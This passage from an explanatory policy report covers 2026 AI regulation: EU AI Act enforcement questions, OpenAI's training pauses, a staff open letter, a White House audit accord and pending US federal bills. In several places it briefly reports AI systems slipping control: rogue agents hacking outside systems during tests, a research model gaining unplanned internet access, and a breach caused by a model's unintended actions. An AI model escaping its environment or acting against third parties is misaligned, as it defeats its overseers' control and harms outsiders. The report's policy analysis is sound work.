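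Commission officials began talking to both companies before the Commission had these powers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters, 31 July). Both handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's questions to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss the loss of control of models.

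The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Commission has no authority over the summer's tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

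The exemption's wording seems to cover a laboratory test of an unreleased model. It fits much less well if the model was already on sale, because it covers only work done before that point. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission may struggle to rely on that exclusion. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, and the companies had meant to keep their tests inside one. The Commission's better argument is probably that a company with powerful models on the market has a continuing duty to assess and reduce their risks, and that careless testing breaches that duty.

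The AI Act names loss of control among the risks that developers must address. On a narrow reading, though, it would not apply while a developer is testing a model before release, which may be when the developer is most likely to lose control of it. Legislators exempted this stage to spare researchers paperwork, at a time when few people expected an unreleased model to harm strangers.

Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission also has non-legal reasons for caution. Bertuzzi says the AI Office is short of staff, and a member of the European Parliament told him that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commerce. President Trump had threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under a different law.

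### Pauses, and why nobody stops alone

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), it announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

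No law required either pause, so both were real self-restraint. But both were short, and the September one was a response to a failure in OpenAI's own controls, much as a factory stops a faulty production line. Pausing because of what a model can do, before anything has gone wrong, would require a far greater sacrifice, because the pause would have no obvious end and competitors would use the time.

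On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The 2024 letter supporting SB 1047 had about a tenth as many signatures. The employees addressed the government instead of their own employers, which fits the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to stop alone. OpenAI had included the same reasoning in its framework a year earlier.

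Uber cited competition in 2013 when it stopped waiting for permission to use unlicensed drivers. Competition is a real constraint, but it is also a convenient excuse, and a company's statements cannot show which one explains its decision. Whether the company supports a binding rule that would also cover its rivals is better evidence. Here the record is mixed. Anthropic supported SB 53 and helped fund candidates who want such rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president funded a committee that opposes state regulation of AI.

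### From a White House accord to federal bills

The Trump administration first cancelled the Biden administration's order on AI safety testing, but it changed course in 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. In May, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). In June the president signed an order asking companies for early access to new models. The order gave the government 30 days for its review instead of the 90 in an earlier draft, a change that Politico called a victory for the industry in a passage quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

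The order was voluntary, but later that month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request, and calls the system a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of politics, calls it voluntary "in name only". Developers of frontier models had previously faced no federal rules, and as late as October the administration had not published its new framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that even which models the framework covered was therefore unclear.

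In September six companies signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they accepted in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later. The accord remains voluntary, and the companies have not said when the auditors must finish, but it revives the outside audit that legislators had dropped from SB 53.

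Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping rules to suit itself.

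The charge of self-interest has some force against any system of approvals, because established companies can afford lawyers and evaluators that newcomers can't. It is weaker against the proposed wait, which would slow the companies with the strongest models and let others catch up. A self-interested motive would not make the proposal wrong.

Three federal bills were pending in December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, which would have been hard to imagine a year earlier.

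Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent checkers but requires approval before any advanced model goes on sale, which would give the administration's current practice a legal basis. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are used, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover a case like the Hugging Face breach. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve.

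How well any of these would work depends partly on the details. A proposal from earlier in 2026 would have made government testing compulsory before release but let a company go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the testing agency's capacity would limit how well such a requirement worked. Uber's 30-day rule for entering cities had the same weakness.

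Eleven AI bills cleared U.S. House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican supporter, and most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
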